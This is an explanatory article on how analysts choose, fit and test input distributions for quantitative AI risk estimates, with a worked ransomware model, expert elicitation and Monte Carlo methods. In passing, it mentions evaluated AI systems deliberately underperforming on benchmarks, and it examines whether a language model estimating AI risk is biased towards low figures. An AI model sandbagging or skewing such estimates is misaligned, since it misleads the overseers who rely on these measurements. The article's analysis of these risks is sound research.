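# Choosing and testing the input distributions in quantitative AI risk estimates

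## What input distributions do in an AI risk estimate

A quantitative AI risk estimate gives numbers for how likely an AI-related harm is and how large it would be, such as the yearly cost of ransomware that criminals run with AI help. Analysts calculate these numbers from a risk model, which is a set of linked quantities such as the number of attackers, the chance that an attack works and the damage when it does. They can't simply look up most of these quantities, so for each one they choose an input distribution, which assigns probabilities to the values the quantity might have. They often have little evidence for that choice, and it can change the result a lot.

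### How a risk model differs from a capability test

AI companies mostly measure capability. Cybench, for example, measures how many capture-the-flag hacking exercises an AI system can solve. Company safety frameworks set thresholds on such abilities. Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rated a model "High" on cyber risk if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, reviewed the developers' thresholds and found that many rely solely on capability benchmarks or narrow threat scenarios.

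A high capability score means that the system could help an attacker. It doesn't measure how many attackers there are, whom they target, whether victims notice in time, or how much damage a successful attack does. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats capability scores as inputs to a risk model, never as its output. It defines risk modelling as scenario building combined with risk estimation. Scenario building lays out the causal steps from a hazard (the source of risk, such as a dangerous skill) to a harm. Risk estimation then estimates how likely that path is and how large the harm would be.

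The output then has units a decision-maker can use. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, aim for claims of the form "X% probability of more than $Y in annual cyber damages". They multiply how often someone sets off a harmful sequence of events by the probability that the whole sequence succeeds and by the harm if it does.

### The example model

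Take a small model of ransomware attacks, the example model, with six inputs:

yearly harm = attacking groups × attempts per group × P(execution) × P(privilege escalation) × P(collection) × harm per success

| Input | Low | Most likely | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking groups | – | 100 | – |
| Attempts per group per year | – | 10 | – |
| Execution succeeds | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| Privilege escalation succeeds | 25% | 70% | 90% |
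| Collection succeeds | 75% | 90% | 95% |
| Harm per successful attack | – | $1 million | – |

Execution means running the attacker's code on the victim's machines, privilege escalation means gaining administrator-level control, and collection means gathering confidential files to use for extortion. The step probabilities are some of Murray and colleagues' own estimates, published in an appendix, for ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms by criminals without AI help. The other figures are illustrative.

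The appendix gives two sets of values for each step because the team planted false figures to test whether an expert reviewer would notice them. The table above uses the genuine values. The planted ones were 60/85/95% for execution, 50/90/98% for privilege escalation and 10/25/40% for collection. This fits the reviewer's comments that the execution and privilege escalation figures he saw were a little high and that he did not expect collection to hinder attackers much. The example model includes only three of the full scenario's twelve probabilities, so it probably overstates how often a real attack succeeds, and its result is not an estimate of actual ransomware losses.

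Each probability is conditional on the steps before it, so the 70% for privilege escalation applies to attacks that have already achieved execution. The probability that A and B both happen equals the probability of A times the probability of B given A (Paté-Cornell, 2025, *Quantitative Risk Analysis*). With the most likely values, an attempt's probability of success is 0.50 × 0.70 × 0.90 = 0.315. If a hundred groups each make ten attempts a year, 315 of the 1,000 attempts succeed, and at $1 million per success the yearly harm is $315 million.

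That figure is a point estimate, a single number with no spread around it. Using the low value for all three inputs gives $37.5 million, and using the high value for all three gives $769.5 million, about twenty times as much. All three guesses are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction, so this gap exaggerates the uncertainty, and we need input distributions to work out by how much.

### Reading a distribution

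A percentile is the value below which a given percentage of the probability lies. The low and high values in the table are 5th and 95th percentiles, not a minimum and a maximum. The team therefore saw a one-in-twenty chance that the true execution rate is under 20% and the same chance that it is over 90%. The most likely value is the mode, the peak of the curve. The median is the 50th percentile. The mean is the average of all the possible values, weighted by probability.

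The mode, median and mean are equal in a symmetrical distribution with one peak, but they can differ widely in a lopsided one. If five successful attacks cost $0.1 million, $0.1 million, $0.3 million, $0.5 million and $4 million, the mode is $0.1 million, the median $0.3 million and the mean $1 million. Only the mean, multiplied by five, gives the total cost of $5 million. The $1 million in the example model therefore has to be a mean. An analyst who asked for a "typical" loss and got the median would multiply 315 successes by $300,000 and report $94.5 million.

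The $315 million figure has a similar weakness because it is a product of modes, which in general is neither the mode nor the mean of the product. For privilege escalation, the most likely value of 70% is 45 points above the low value and only 20 points below the high one, so most smooth curves through those values have a mean below 70%.

Paté-Cornell considers even a correct mean insufficient for a risk-averse decision-maker, who puts more weight on the extremes. She would describe a risk by the chances that losses exceed different levels, which requires a whole distribution.

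### Ignorance and luck

Paté-Cornell uses a die to distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. If the die is balanced, each face has a known probability of 1/6, but nobody knows which face will come up. This is aleatory variability, the variation from case to case that remains even when the underlying rates are known. If the die may be loaded, the probabilities are also uncertain. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge, and more evidence, such as the results of many throws, can reduce it.

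Both appear in the example model, but in very different amounts. Even if the analyst knew that exactly 31.5% of attempts succeed in the long run, a given year's 1,000 attempts would rarely produce exactly 315 successes. If the attempts succeed or fail independently, the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is √(1,000 × 0.315 × 0.685), or about 15 successes and $15 million. It rises to about $31 million if the losses vary as they did among the five attacks above. This variation from luck is small compared with the range of $37.5 million to $769.5 million that results from not knowing the rates. Luck would matter more if one rare attack could cost billions. Murray and colleagues concede that their estimates capture only the uncertainty about the mean, and so probably understate the total risk when losses have a fat tail, meaning that extreme values are not very rare.

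Touzet and colleagues say the epistemic part of the uncertainty is so large for AI because historical data are scarce and outside researchers have limited access to the systems. They add that developers train these systems by optimisation instead of designing them part by part, so there is no blueprint from which to predict behaviour, and observing a system in the laboratory is unlikely to establish how it will behave elsewhere.

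The evidence for the model's cyber inputs is hardly stronger, even with AI left out. The evidence for the execution estimate included a finding that 6% of one security company's alerts concerned suspicious PowerShell scripts (PowerShell is a Windows scripting tool that attackers misuse), and Murray and colleagues warned that the "source material is weak". Their rationale for a planted fake figure of 85% cited the same 6%, this time as a sign that such scripts are hard to flag. The reviewer objected to the fake figure, but the statistic alone could not have ruled it out. Replacing 50% with 85% in the example model raises the result from $315 million to about $536 million.

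When evidence does arrive, Bayes' rule gives the way to use it. The prior is the distribution that an analyst assigns to a quantity before taking a given body of evidence into account, and the posterior is the distribution afterwards. Suppose an analyst thinks that execution succeeds either 30% or 70% of the time and gives each rate a prior probability of one half. Then a recorded attempt succeeds. The analyst multiplies each prior probability by the chance of that success:

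- for the 70% rate, 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35
- for the 30% rate, 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15

Dividing each product by their sum, 0.50, gives a posterior probability of 70% for the higher rate and 30% for the lower one. The mean rate rises from 50% to 58%. Three successes in a row would have raised the probability of the higher rate to about 93%, and after a few hundred records the prior would hardly affect the result. Analysts of AI risk rarely have that many records, so the prior still has a large effect on their results.

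### One Monte Carlo draw

Monte Carlo simulation carries the input distributions through to the result. The computer draws each uncertain input at random, calculates the result, and does this many times over. In the example model, one draw goes like this:

1. The computer picks a random number between 0 and 1 for execution and finds the value at that percentile. A random number of 0.05 gives 20%, and 0.95 gives 90%. For most other numbers the value depends on the curve that the analyst has drawn through the three known points. Say it comes out at 38%.
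2. It does the same for privilege escalation and collection, with fresh random numbers, and gets 74% and 88%.
3. It multiplies: 0.38 × 0.74 × 0.88 = 0.247, which over 1,000 attempts at $1 million per success makes $247 million.
4. It records the result and starts again.

The next draw might be 72%, 81% and 93%, which gives a yearly harm of $542 million. After 10,000 draws, the average result approximates the mean, the 500th smallest is roughly the 5th percentile, and the share of results above $500 million estimates the probability that yearly harm exceeds that amount. The numbers of groups and attempts and the harm per success are fixed here, but a fuller model would draw them too.

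Murray and colleagues run a single loop of this kind, drawing one value for each quantity on each pass. The resulting spread reflects uncertainty about the rates but not chance variation from year to year, so it is a distribution over the *expected* yearly harm.

### Where the practice came from

The method comes from nuclear engineering, mainly from the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975). In a fact sheet, the Commission calls the study the first full-scope use of probabilistic risk assessment, which is what engineers call this kind of modelling. Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology directed some 60 people over three years. None of the about 50 commercial reactors of the relevant type then running in the United States had had an accident with a significant release of radioactivity, so the risks "had to be estimated, rather than measured".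 The team used fault trees, diagrams that trace a system failure back to the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it.

Those trees required failure rates for pumps, valves and much else. The study's data volume, *Failure Data, Appendix III to Reactor Safety Study* (1975), contrasts two ways of supplying them. In a point calculation, the analyst looks for one accurate value per component, using data that match its type, manufacturer and operating conditions as closely as possible. Rasmussen's team instead gave each rate a range and a probability distribution. They needed results accurate only to about a factor of ten, so they could use data with large error spreads.

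Thomas Wellock, the historian of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes the study's rough reception in a short account also titled *The Reactor Safety Study*. The executive summary presented very low accident probabilities with more confidence than the limited data could support. A review committee under the physicist Harold Lewis praised the method but called some of the calculations "indefensible" and criticized the summary for ignoring the uncertainty. The commission disavowed the summary, but its *NRC Statement on Risk Assessment and the Reactor Safety Study Report* (1979) still supported wider use of the method in regulation. The accident at Three Mile Island happened two months later and involved a small loss of coolant and operator error, both of which the study had identified as significant contributors to the risk of a meltdown.

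Work on reactor fault trees also showed how much the shape of the input distributions can matter. In *A Comparison of Methods for Uncertainty Analysis*, Martz, Beckman and colleagues at Los Alamos tested several ways of carrying uncertainty through such trees and found Monte Carlo simulation superior. Their results were especially sensitive to whether the input distributions were symmetric or asymmetric, but several asymmetric distributions, including the log-normal and log-uniform, gave quite similar results.

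### Who builds such models for AI

SaferAI, the organisation behind the Murray paper, has published the most explicit procedure discussed here, which has six steps. The team first picks scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and attack, then pruning the combinations, of which there are 560 in cybersecurity. It breaks each scenario into the number of actors, the attempts per actor, the probability of each step and the damage, and then estimates what each of these would be without AI. Next it selects key risk indicators, which are measurable signs of what an AI system can do, and so far these are benchmarks. Experts link benchmark scores to input values, and a Monte Carlo simulation combines everything.

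Comparing the results with and without AI gives the uplift, the change in a risk quantity that access to an AI system causes. If AI raised attempts per group from 10 to 15 in the example model and changed nothing else, yearly harm would rise from $315 million to $472.5 million, an uplift of $157.5 million.

A companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), applies the procedure to cyberattacks and represents the scenarios as Bayesian networks, diagrams in which nodes stand for events or states and arrows show which depend on which. Jackson and colleagues, at UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, propose the same tool and work through a case study on phishing. Luca Righetti and John Halstead, at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), have made estimates from hypothetical test results. One of these, as Murray and colleagues describe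 it, assumes that AI raises the share of science and engineering undergraduates able to synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza by ten percentage points, and estimates how much more likely an epidemic started by a lone terrorist becomes.

### The choices an analyst has to make

Once the structure of a risk model is fixed, the analyst still faces a series of decisions about its inputs, roughly in this order:

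1. Where the numbers come from. The 20/50/90% for execution could rest on incident records, on expert judgement or on some mixture of the two.
2. Which curve to draw through them, and where it should stop. Three points leave open what happens below the 5th percentile and above the 95th.
3. What to assume when there are neither data nor a usable judgement. A common answer is a flat distribution, which gives equal probability to equal intervals between two limits. An analyst can also decline to pick one distribution and carry a whole set of them.
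4. Which prior to place on deployment conditions: who will use an AI system, how often, for what, with which tools and behind which safeguards. For a system not yet released, all of this lies in the future.
5. How to combine the inputs, and in particular whether they move together. More groups may take up ransomware if attacks start to succeed more often, and the example model, as it stands, ignores this.
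6. How to test the result, by changing the inputs or their distributions and measuring how far the answer moves.

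## Getting numbers from data and expert judgement

The best evidence for an input such as the 50% for execution would be a large dataset of real attacks on similar firms, with failures recorded as carefully as successes. Public datasets like that are rare, so analysts also use experiments and benchmark scores, and for most inputs they rely on expert judgement.

### Incident counts and base rates

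A base rate is how often something has happened in the past. It reflects the effects of careless attackers, unpatched servers and alert staff, which a laboratory test can only imitate. SaferAI built the no-AI baseline of its cyber models from base rates and case studies as far as it could.

But incident records have large, systematic gaps. According to *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, attackers publish very little, mostly about attacks that worked. Victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations, and they can only report attacks they notice. Jackson and colleagues add that industry reports may overstate threats such as phishing because fear of them sells products.

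Recording failures less often than successes can by itself badly distort an estimated success rate. Suppose 315 of the 1,000 attempts in the example model succeed, but the records include only three in five successes and one in five failures. An analyst would find 189 successes among 326 recorded attempts and conclude that 58% of attempts succeed, when the true rate is 31.5%.

Records also go out of date, because ransom payments swing from year to year and criminals change their methods. The Clop ransomware group, for example, used to encrypt its victims' files as well as steal them, but now it increasingly just steals them. Somewhat older records are useful, however, for estimating a baseline without AI. Most of SaferAI's statistics came from the two or three years before its 2025 study, when, in its view, few criminals used AI. Newer records will contain more AI-assisted attacks, which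 analysts will have to separate out before they can use the records to update the baseline.

For the rarest harms the count is zero, but even that is evidence about the rate. Murray and colleagues note that the lack of biological attacks in recent years sets an upper bound on how frequent they are. If attacks arrive at random at a constant yearly rate *r*, the chance of seeing none in *n* years is e^(−*rn*). At a rate of 0.15 a year, the chance of seeing none in 20 years is about 5%, so 20 years without an attack make a rate above about one in seven years implausible. They do little to distinguish a rate of one in 200 years from one in 2,000.

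Luca Righetti's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), the GovAI estimate mentioned earlier, deals with a harm of this kind. It starts from a ten-percentage-point rise in the share of science and engineering students able to make a complex pathogen, which describes only ability. To estimate the chance of an epidemic from this, an analyst also needs base rates for how many people try and how often a capable person succeeds.

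The following numbers are invented to show the arithmetic and aren't Righetti's. Suppose one person with this level of training sets out to start an epidemic each year, 5% of such people can make the pathogen, and one in ten of those who can make it goes on to cause an epidemic. The yearly probability is 1 × 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.5%. If the share who can make the pathogen rises by ten percentage points to 15%, the probability rises to 1.5%. If only one person per decade tries, the two figures become 0.05% and 0.15%. Twenty years without an epidemic would be unsurprising at either baseline (the chance is about 90% at 0.5% a year and 99% at 0.05%), so we can't use the historical record to choose between them. We can't use the AI test to do so either. The calculation also assumes that would-be attackers are as capable as the average graduate, which may be false.

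### Uplift studies

An uplift study gives some people access to an AI system, withholds it from others, and compares how well the two groups do a task. It measures the effect of AI directly, which is seldom possible with incident records. Murray and colleagues call uplift studies and red-teaming (in which experts try to draw harmful behaviour out of a system) the most comprehensive options, but they use neither. Both are expensive, and the results apply to one AI model and soon go out of date.

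Small groups of testers also give imprecise estimates. Suppose 10 of 20 testers manage to run their code on a practice network without AI, and 14 of 20 manage it with AI. The measured uplift is 20 percentage points, with a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5/20 + 0.7 × 0.3/20), or about 15 points, so a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −10 to +50 points. Adding those limits to the example model's 50% for execution gives a yearly harm of $252 million to $630 million.

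Nobody can recruit a state's best espionage teams for a realistic trial, and trials can only test AI systems that already exist. Volunteers may also have less time and motivation than a criminal group, in which case a trial would understate how much the same system could help criminals.

Murray and colleagues would also like to use uplift studies to check the risk model. Analysts would register the effect they expect before a study begins, then compare it with the result. This seems more informative than asking more experts whether they agree, since two groups of experts can make the same mistake.

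### Turning benchmark scores into inputs

Benchmarks are cheap, and evaluators can run the same one on every new AI system. But somebody has to convert the scores into values for the inputs. SaferAI's conversion has four steps:

1. Choose a benchmark for each input. The team examined more than twenty cyber benchmarks and kept two, Cybench and BountyBench. BountyBench consists of 40 real vulnerabilities from programmes that pay hackers to report them. The team wanted benchmarks that the best AI systems were far from completing, with tasks that it could rank by difficulty and score without using another AI system as the judge.
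2. Rank the tasks and pick about five of increasing difficulty. For Cybench, the measure of difficulty is the time that the fastest human team needed. BountyBench has no reliable measure, so a language model ranked its tasks and an expert checked part of the ranking.
3. Ask experts what value the input would take if a given task were the hardest one that the attacker's AI system could solve. "Solve" here means succeeding more than nine times in ten.
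4. Interpolate between the answers, so that any other score also yields a value.

For example, experts might put execution at 60% for an AI system that gets as far as the third task and at 68% for one that gets as far as the fourth. A system halfway between them would get 64%, which would raise the yearly harm in the example model from $315 million to about $403 million.

Unlike an uplift study, this procedure can cover future AI systems. But the experts supply every number on the risk side of the conversion, so the result is still an expert judgement linked to a test score.

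A benchmark is often a poor match for the input it is used to estimate. Neither benchmark measures social engineering (tricking people into giving access), so the experts had to guess an AI system's skill in deception from its skill in hacking. Different AI systems also solve the tasks in different orders, which makes "the hardest task it can solve" ambiguous. If evaluators underestimate a system, because they tried too little or because the system deliberately underperformed, every input that depends on the score will be too low.

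The scale also has an upper limit, because once AI systems solve every task, the conversion gives all of them the same risk, however much their abilities differ. The state of the art was still below that limit in SaferAI's runs of October 2025, at 55% of the tasks on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench.

### How the IDEA protocol questions experts

SaferAI puts these questions to experts through the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate). It is a version of the Delphi method, in which experts make estimates, learn what the others think and then estimate again.

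In the first round, each expert studies the scenario alone and writes down estimates with reasons. The organisers collect these and hold a discussion about any large disagreements. In SaferAI's study, superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) led the discussion and questioned the experts about their reasoning. The experts then make a second set of estimates, again alone, but they don't have to agree with the group or change their numbers. The organisers combine these second estimates.

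For each quantity, the expert answers four questions:

1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that the true value lies between your lowest and highest?

This is meant to reduce overconfidence. People asked for a 90% range tend to make it too narrow, so here they choose a range that seems natural to them and then say how confident they are in it.

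The drawback is that experts give their ranges at different confidence levels. For example, an expert might give a best guess of 40% for execution and be 60% confident that the value lies between 20% and 60%. An analyst can convert this to a 90% range by multiplying the distance from the best guess to each end by 90/60, or 1.5. The distances grow from 20 percentage points to 30, so the range becomes 10% to 70%. In the example model, with the other steps at their most likely values, the original range corresponds to a yearly harm of $126 million to $378 million, and the rescaled range corresponds to $63 million to $441 million.

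This linear rule is only a convention. If the expert's uncertainty followed a bell curve, the distances would grow by a factor of about 1.95, and the 90% range would be roughly 1% to 79%. The rule can also produce impossible values. For example, if an expert gives a best guess of 15% and a range of 5% to 40% with 50% confidence, the rescaled range is −3% to 60%. SaferAI avoids the rescaling by fitting a curve directly to each expert's stated range and confidence.

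Murray and colleagues mostly break an attack into small steps and ask experts about each one, because small steps are easier to estimate and readers can see which step contributes most to the risk. They concede that this can make the estimate less accurate. An expert who judges a whole attack can allow for routes that the model omits. Experts who judge separate steps may each have a different attack in mind, and the product of their answers may then not correspond to any attack that could really happen.

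Small steps also take a lot of work to estimate. The ransomware scenario behind the example model has ten inputs at five capability levels, so each expert had to give 50 best guesses, with ranges and reasons, twice. To save effort, SaferAI doesn't ask about probabilities that are already 85% or higher without AI. In the example model, this rule would exempt collection, which has a probability of 90%. Not asking about it would lose little accuracy, because raising it to 100% would increase the yearly harm by only 11%.

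SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. They agreed much less on open-ended quantities, such as the number of attackers, than on probabilities, which can't exceed 100%. One expert gave a value for AI-assisted attackers that was a third of the no-AI baseline, and another gave the same answer at all five capability levels. These answers look more like the slips people make after dozens of estimates than like considered opinions.

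### Combining experts who disagree

The simplest way to combine experts is to average their numbers for each input. Suppose expert A puts execution at 30% and privilege escalation at 40%, expert B puts them at 80% and 90%, and both accept 90% for collection. The averages are 55% and 65%, and the yearly harm comes to about $322 million.

Expert A's own numbers give $108 million and B's give $648 million, so neither believes the $322 million figure. SaferAI's simulation preserves this disagreement by picking one expert at random on each draw and taking every input from that person. Half of the draws would then centre on $108 million and half on $648 million, with a mean of $378 million. This mean is higher than $322 million because B is more pessimistic than A on both steps, and averaging each step separately ignores that correlation.

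Sampling whole experts can let one extreme view dominate the mean. If eight experts imply $300 million and a ninth implies $10 billion, the mean is about $1.4 billion while the median stays at $300 million. Similarly, in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, the mean of the human experts' total risk lay above the middle half of the distribution. The ninth expert may be the only one who has understood the danger, or may have misread the question. The simulation can't show which is true, so a decision-maker also needs the experts' reasons.

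Jackson and colleagues also discuss how to combine an expert's view with data that arrive later. They propose weighting the view as if it came from a dataset, with more imaginary observations for a more confident expert. They give no numerical example, but the arithmetic is simple for a single probability. An expert who puts the probability of execution at 50%, with a weight of ten observations, is treated as having seen five successes and five failures. If 14 of 20 real attempts then succeed, the total is 19 successes in 30, or 63%. With a weight of 100, the total would be 64 in 120, or 53%, so the real attempts would raise the estimate by only about three percentage points.

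The same arithmetic shows how little information the example model's inputs contain. The range of 20% to 90% for execution is about as wide as the uncertainty left by four or five observed attempts, so a few dozen reliable records would far outweigh it.

The proposal to weight experts by confidence depends on confident experts being right more often, and SaferAI's study gives some reason to doubt this. The team checked whether experts who were far from the group's average also gave wider ranges, as they should if they took their colleagues' disagreement seriously. The rank correlation between the two, which would be 1 for a perfect match, ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 across the experts and averaged 0.38. Some experts were therefore far from the average but no less sure of themselves, and weighting by confidence would reward them for it. Cooke's method, which Jackson and colleagues list among the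 options for elicitation, weights experts by how well they do on questions with known answers. That seems safer where suitable questions exist.

### The test with planted figures

SaferAI also has experts review finished estimates. Murray and colleagues tested this step with the planted figures described in the first section. They altered three of the twelve probabilities in the ransomware scenario, rewrote the reasons to match and sent everything to one reviewer. They warned him that the scenario might contain false values but didn't say how many or which. He objected to all three, and the team concluded that the process works as planned, at least for cyber risk.

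This result is encouraging, but it comes from one reviewer and three altered figures. A reviewer who catches only 37% of such errors would still catch all three about one time in twenty, so the result can't rule out a detection rate that low. The published log covers only the altered figures, so a reader can't tell whether he also objected to most of the nine genuine ones. This matters because a reviewer who objects to everything will catch every error. The warning also matters, because reviewers don't normally expect sabotage.

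His correction for execution may be the most useful result. Shown the planted 85% in place of the team's 50%, he suggested 60%. In the example model, that lowers the yearly harm from $536 million to $378 million, which removes most of the error but leaves the result 20% above the original. He may have believed in 60%, or seeing 85% may have raised his answer, an effect psychologists call anchoring. SaferAI lists anchoring as a weakness of reviewing finished models. A better test would give the genuine figures to some reviewers and the false ones to others, without a warning, and compare their corrections.

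### Language models as estimators

SaferAI had nine scenarios, and human experts took weeks or months over one. For the other eight, SaferAI had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer the same kind of questions in the role of five invented specialists, such as the leader of a team that tests companies' defences by attacking them.

Murray and colleagues summarise several checks that the team ran before relying on such estimates. The model could tell hard Cybench tasks from easy ones by their descriptions. Its estimates generally rose with the difficulty of the benchmark tasks and moved in sensible directions when the team changed the attacker's skill or the victim's defences. The trends and reasons it gave closely matched those of one of two groups of human experts, but this does not show which group was right.

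The team also asked for the same uplift twice, once based on AI systems' Cybench scores and once based on their BountyBench scores. The answers were always within 3.6 percentage points of each other. A shift of that size in execution would change the example model's result by about $23 million, which is small compared with the other uncertainties. However, this agreement is evidence only of consistency, because estimates that were 30 percentage points too low on both benchmarks could agree just as closely.

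In the full comparison, on the one scenario that both humans and the language model estimated, the model's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never differed by more than 15%. For quantities such as the number of attackers, its estimates were up to 70% lower. Because these gaps multiplied, the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk was in some cases more than ten times the model's. The five invented specialists also disagreed with one another less than the real experts did, probably in part because one model was playing all of them. SaferAI advises against using the exact numbers for decisions.

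No one knows the true values in that scenario, so we can't tell whose estimates were closer. *OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on questions with known answers. The researchers calculated 178 statistics from three large datasets on jobs, company finance and health. The models were unlikely to have memorised these statistics, such as the average weight of American adults who have diabetes and a certain level of mercury in their blood. For each statistic, the models had to give a whole distribution.

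On average, a language model's distribution was about as accurate as an estimate from five random samples of the data. One of the better models, OpenAI's o4-mini, came closer to the truth than a five-sample estimate in 37% of questions on jobs, 51% on finance and 74% on health. Against a 30-sample estimate, these shares fell to 9% for jobs and 38% for health but stayed at 51% for finance. The models' confidence only weakly indicated their accuracy, and they tended to guess too high. Rewording the instructions made no real difference. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

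The same study supports a modest use of language models. Starting from o4-mini's distribution and updating it with real samples usually gave a more accurate answer than starting from a nearly flat distribution. In Jackson and colleagues' terms, an analyst could count a language model's estimate as about five imaginary observations, so that real data would soon outweigh it. It isn't known whether five is the right number for ransomware. There is also no general correction for bias, because the models' estimates were too high for salaries and cholesterol but lower than human experts' estimates for criminals.

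Another objection is that AI systems would be estimating the risk from AI systems. In SaferAI's study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 supplied the estimates, and its own Cybench score defined the "state of the art" level whose risk it was estimating. Its developer, Anthropic, has a commercial interest in low estimates, and training could unintentionally bias a model towards them. A model may also overlook attacks that it couldn't carry out itself.

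The low estimates are consistent with this worry but don't confirm it, because there are other possible explanations. The published prompt describes an unnamed, hypothetical AI system by the hardest task it can solve, so the estimator had no direct cue that it was judging its own level. The prompt also includes an instruction to allow for AI errors that waste an attacker's time. This may partly explain why, in the scenarios on state espionage and on ransomware against large firms, the estimator cited this kind of friction and put the risk with current AI below the risk without AI. Analysts could put the same questions, with and without that instruction, to models from several developers. Large differences between models would expose a bias specific to one company's model, but models trained on similar text could still share an error.

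## Choosing the shape and limits of a distribution

An expert who gives 20%, 50% and 90% for execution has fixed three points on a curve. The analyst still has to draw the rest, including the parts below the 5th percentile and above the 95th. The usual method is to pick a distribution family, which is a formula for a curve with a few adjustable numbers called parameters, and then to set the parameters so that the curve matches the expert's figures. These are the common choices:

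| Family | Typical use | Parameters | Limits | Beyond the expert's range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta | Probabilities | α and β | 0 and 1 | Usually thins out towards 0 and 1 |
| Triangular | Counts and losses | Minimum, most likely, maximum | The minimum and maximum | Nothing, if the expert's figures serve as the limits |
| PERT | Counts and losses | The same three | The same | The same, with less probability near a distant limit |
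| Gamma | Counts and losses | Shape and scale | 0, no maximum | Thins out about as fast as an exponential curve |
| Lognormal | Losses, and other products of many factors | Mean and standard deviation of the logarithm | 0, no maximum | Thins out slowly |
| Generalised Pareto | Extreme losses | Threshold, scale and shape | The threshold, usually no maximum | Thins out very slowly when the shape parameter is positive |

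### Beta distributions for probabilities

A beta distribution takes values only between 0 and 1, and it can be skewed in either direction. Its mean is α/(α + β). If α and β are both above 1, it has a single peak at (α − 1)/(α + β − 2).

For privilege escalation, the expert range of 25% to 90% matches a beta distribution with α = 3 and β = 2 almost exactly. This distribution peaks at 67%, close to the 70% in the example model, but its mean is 60%. Using the mean instead of the model's most likely value of 70% lowers the estimated yearly harm from $315 million to $270 million.

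Execution is harder to fit because a beta distribution has two parameters and the expert gave three numbers. A beta that peaks at 50% must be symmetrical, but the expert's range of 20% to 90% is not centered on 50%. Keeping the range gives α of about 2.5 and β of about 1.9, with a peak near 63% and a mean of 57%. Keeping the peak and the width of the range gives a mean of 50% and a range of 15% to 85%. With the other steps at their most likely values, yearly harm is $359 million under the first choice and $315 million under the second. A numerical fit to all three numbers falls between these two and reproduces none of the three exactly.

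Analysts can ask experts for the most likely value, or mode, even though the calculation needs the mean. According to *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, earlier research found that experts tend to report the mode whatever they are asked for, and report it more accurately. Averaging modes across experts would be unsound, but analysts can fit a curve to a mode and a range, then calculate the mean from the curve.

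Murray and colleagues use beta distributions for every probability and give three reasons. The curve can be strongly skewed in either direction, and its limits rule out impossible values. It is also easy to update, because α and β act as counts of imaginary successes and failures, to which an analyst adds the observed ones.

These are good reasons to use a beta distribution for an ordinary success rate. But a beta with one peak poorly describes a step that works either nearly always or hardly ever, depending on whether defenders have fixed a particular vulnerability. For such a step, an analyst can assign a probability to each case and give each its own distribution.

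### Triangular and PERT distributions for counts

A triangular distribution rises in a straight line from the minimum to the most likely value, then falls in a straight line to the maximum. A PERT distribution is a beta distribution scaled to the same limits. It comes from a method for estimating how long project tasks take, and its mean gives the most likely value four times the weight of each limit.

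Suppose an expert says that the number of attacking groups is at least 0, most likely 100 and at most 1,000. The two means are:

- triangular: (0 + 100 + 1,000)/3 = 367
- PERT: (0 + 4 × 100 + 1,000)/6 = 233

The example model, with 100 groups, gave a yearly harm of $315 million. The mean is $735 million with PERT and about $1.16 billion with the triangular distribution. The chance of more than 500 groups is 7% under PERT and 28% under the triangular distribution. PERT suits an expert who is fairly sure of the most likely value, and the triangular distribution one who is not. The expert said nothing that would settle which is right, so the analyst could ask directly for the chance of more than 500 groups.

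The result also depends on what the expert meant by "highest". The calculation above treats 1,000 as an absolute maximum. If the expert meant a 95th percentile, the curve has to continue past it. With the minimum still at 0, the triangular distribution's maximum rises to about 1,270 and its mean to 458. The PERT distribution's maximum rises to about 2,000 and its mean to about 400. For PERT, this changes the mean by more than the choice between the two families did.

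Murray and colleagues avoid the mistake. They use PERT for quantities with no natural maximum, and they use a computer to find the limits that best fit each expert's range and stated confidence. The fitted maximum is therefore usually higher than any value the expert gave. It is still a hard limit, though, and its position depends on the formula. If the fitted maximum is 2,000 groups, the distribution gives 2,001 a probability of zero, even though no expert judged it impossible.

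### Losses and heavy tails

An analyst often knows only that losses range over several orders of magnitude. If a lognormal has a 5th percentile of $0.1 million per successful attack and a 95th percentile of $10 million, its median is $1 million, because $1 million is ten times the lower figure and a tenth of the upper one. The standard deviation of its logarithm, σ, is ln(100)/(2 × 1.645), or 1.40. The mean is the median multiplied by e^(σ²/2), or about $2.7 million.

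The following table compares this lognormal with four alternatives. The flat distribution has the two figures as its limits. The PERT curve has a minimum of zero, the same most likely value as the lognormal ($0.14 million) and the same 95th percentile, but it can't also match the 5th. The last row replaces the part of the lognormal above $10 million with a power law, under which the chance of exceeding a loss *x* is proportional to *x*^(−1.24).

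| Distribution of loss per attack | Mean | 99th percentile | 99.9th percentile | Maximum | Mean yearly harm from 315 successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | $5.05m | $9.9m | $10m | $10m | $1.59bn |
| PERT | $3.7m | $13m | $16m | $22m | $1.18bn |
| Gamma | $3.1m | $16m | $24m | none | $0.99bn |
| Lognormal | $2.7m | $26m | $76m | none | $0.84bn |
| Lognormal with power-law tail | $4.2m | $37m | $235m | none | $1.31bn |

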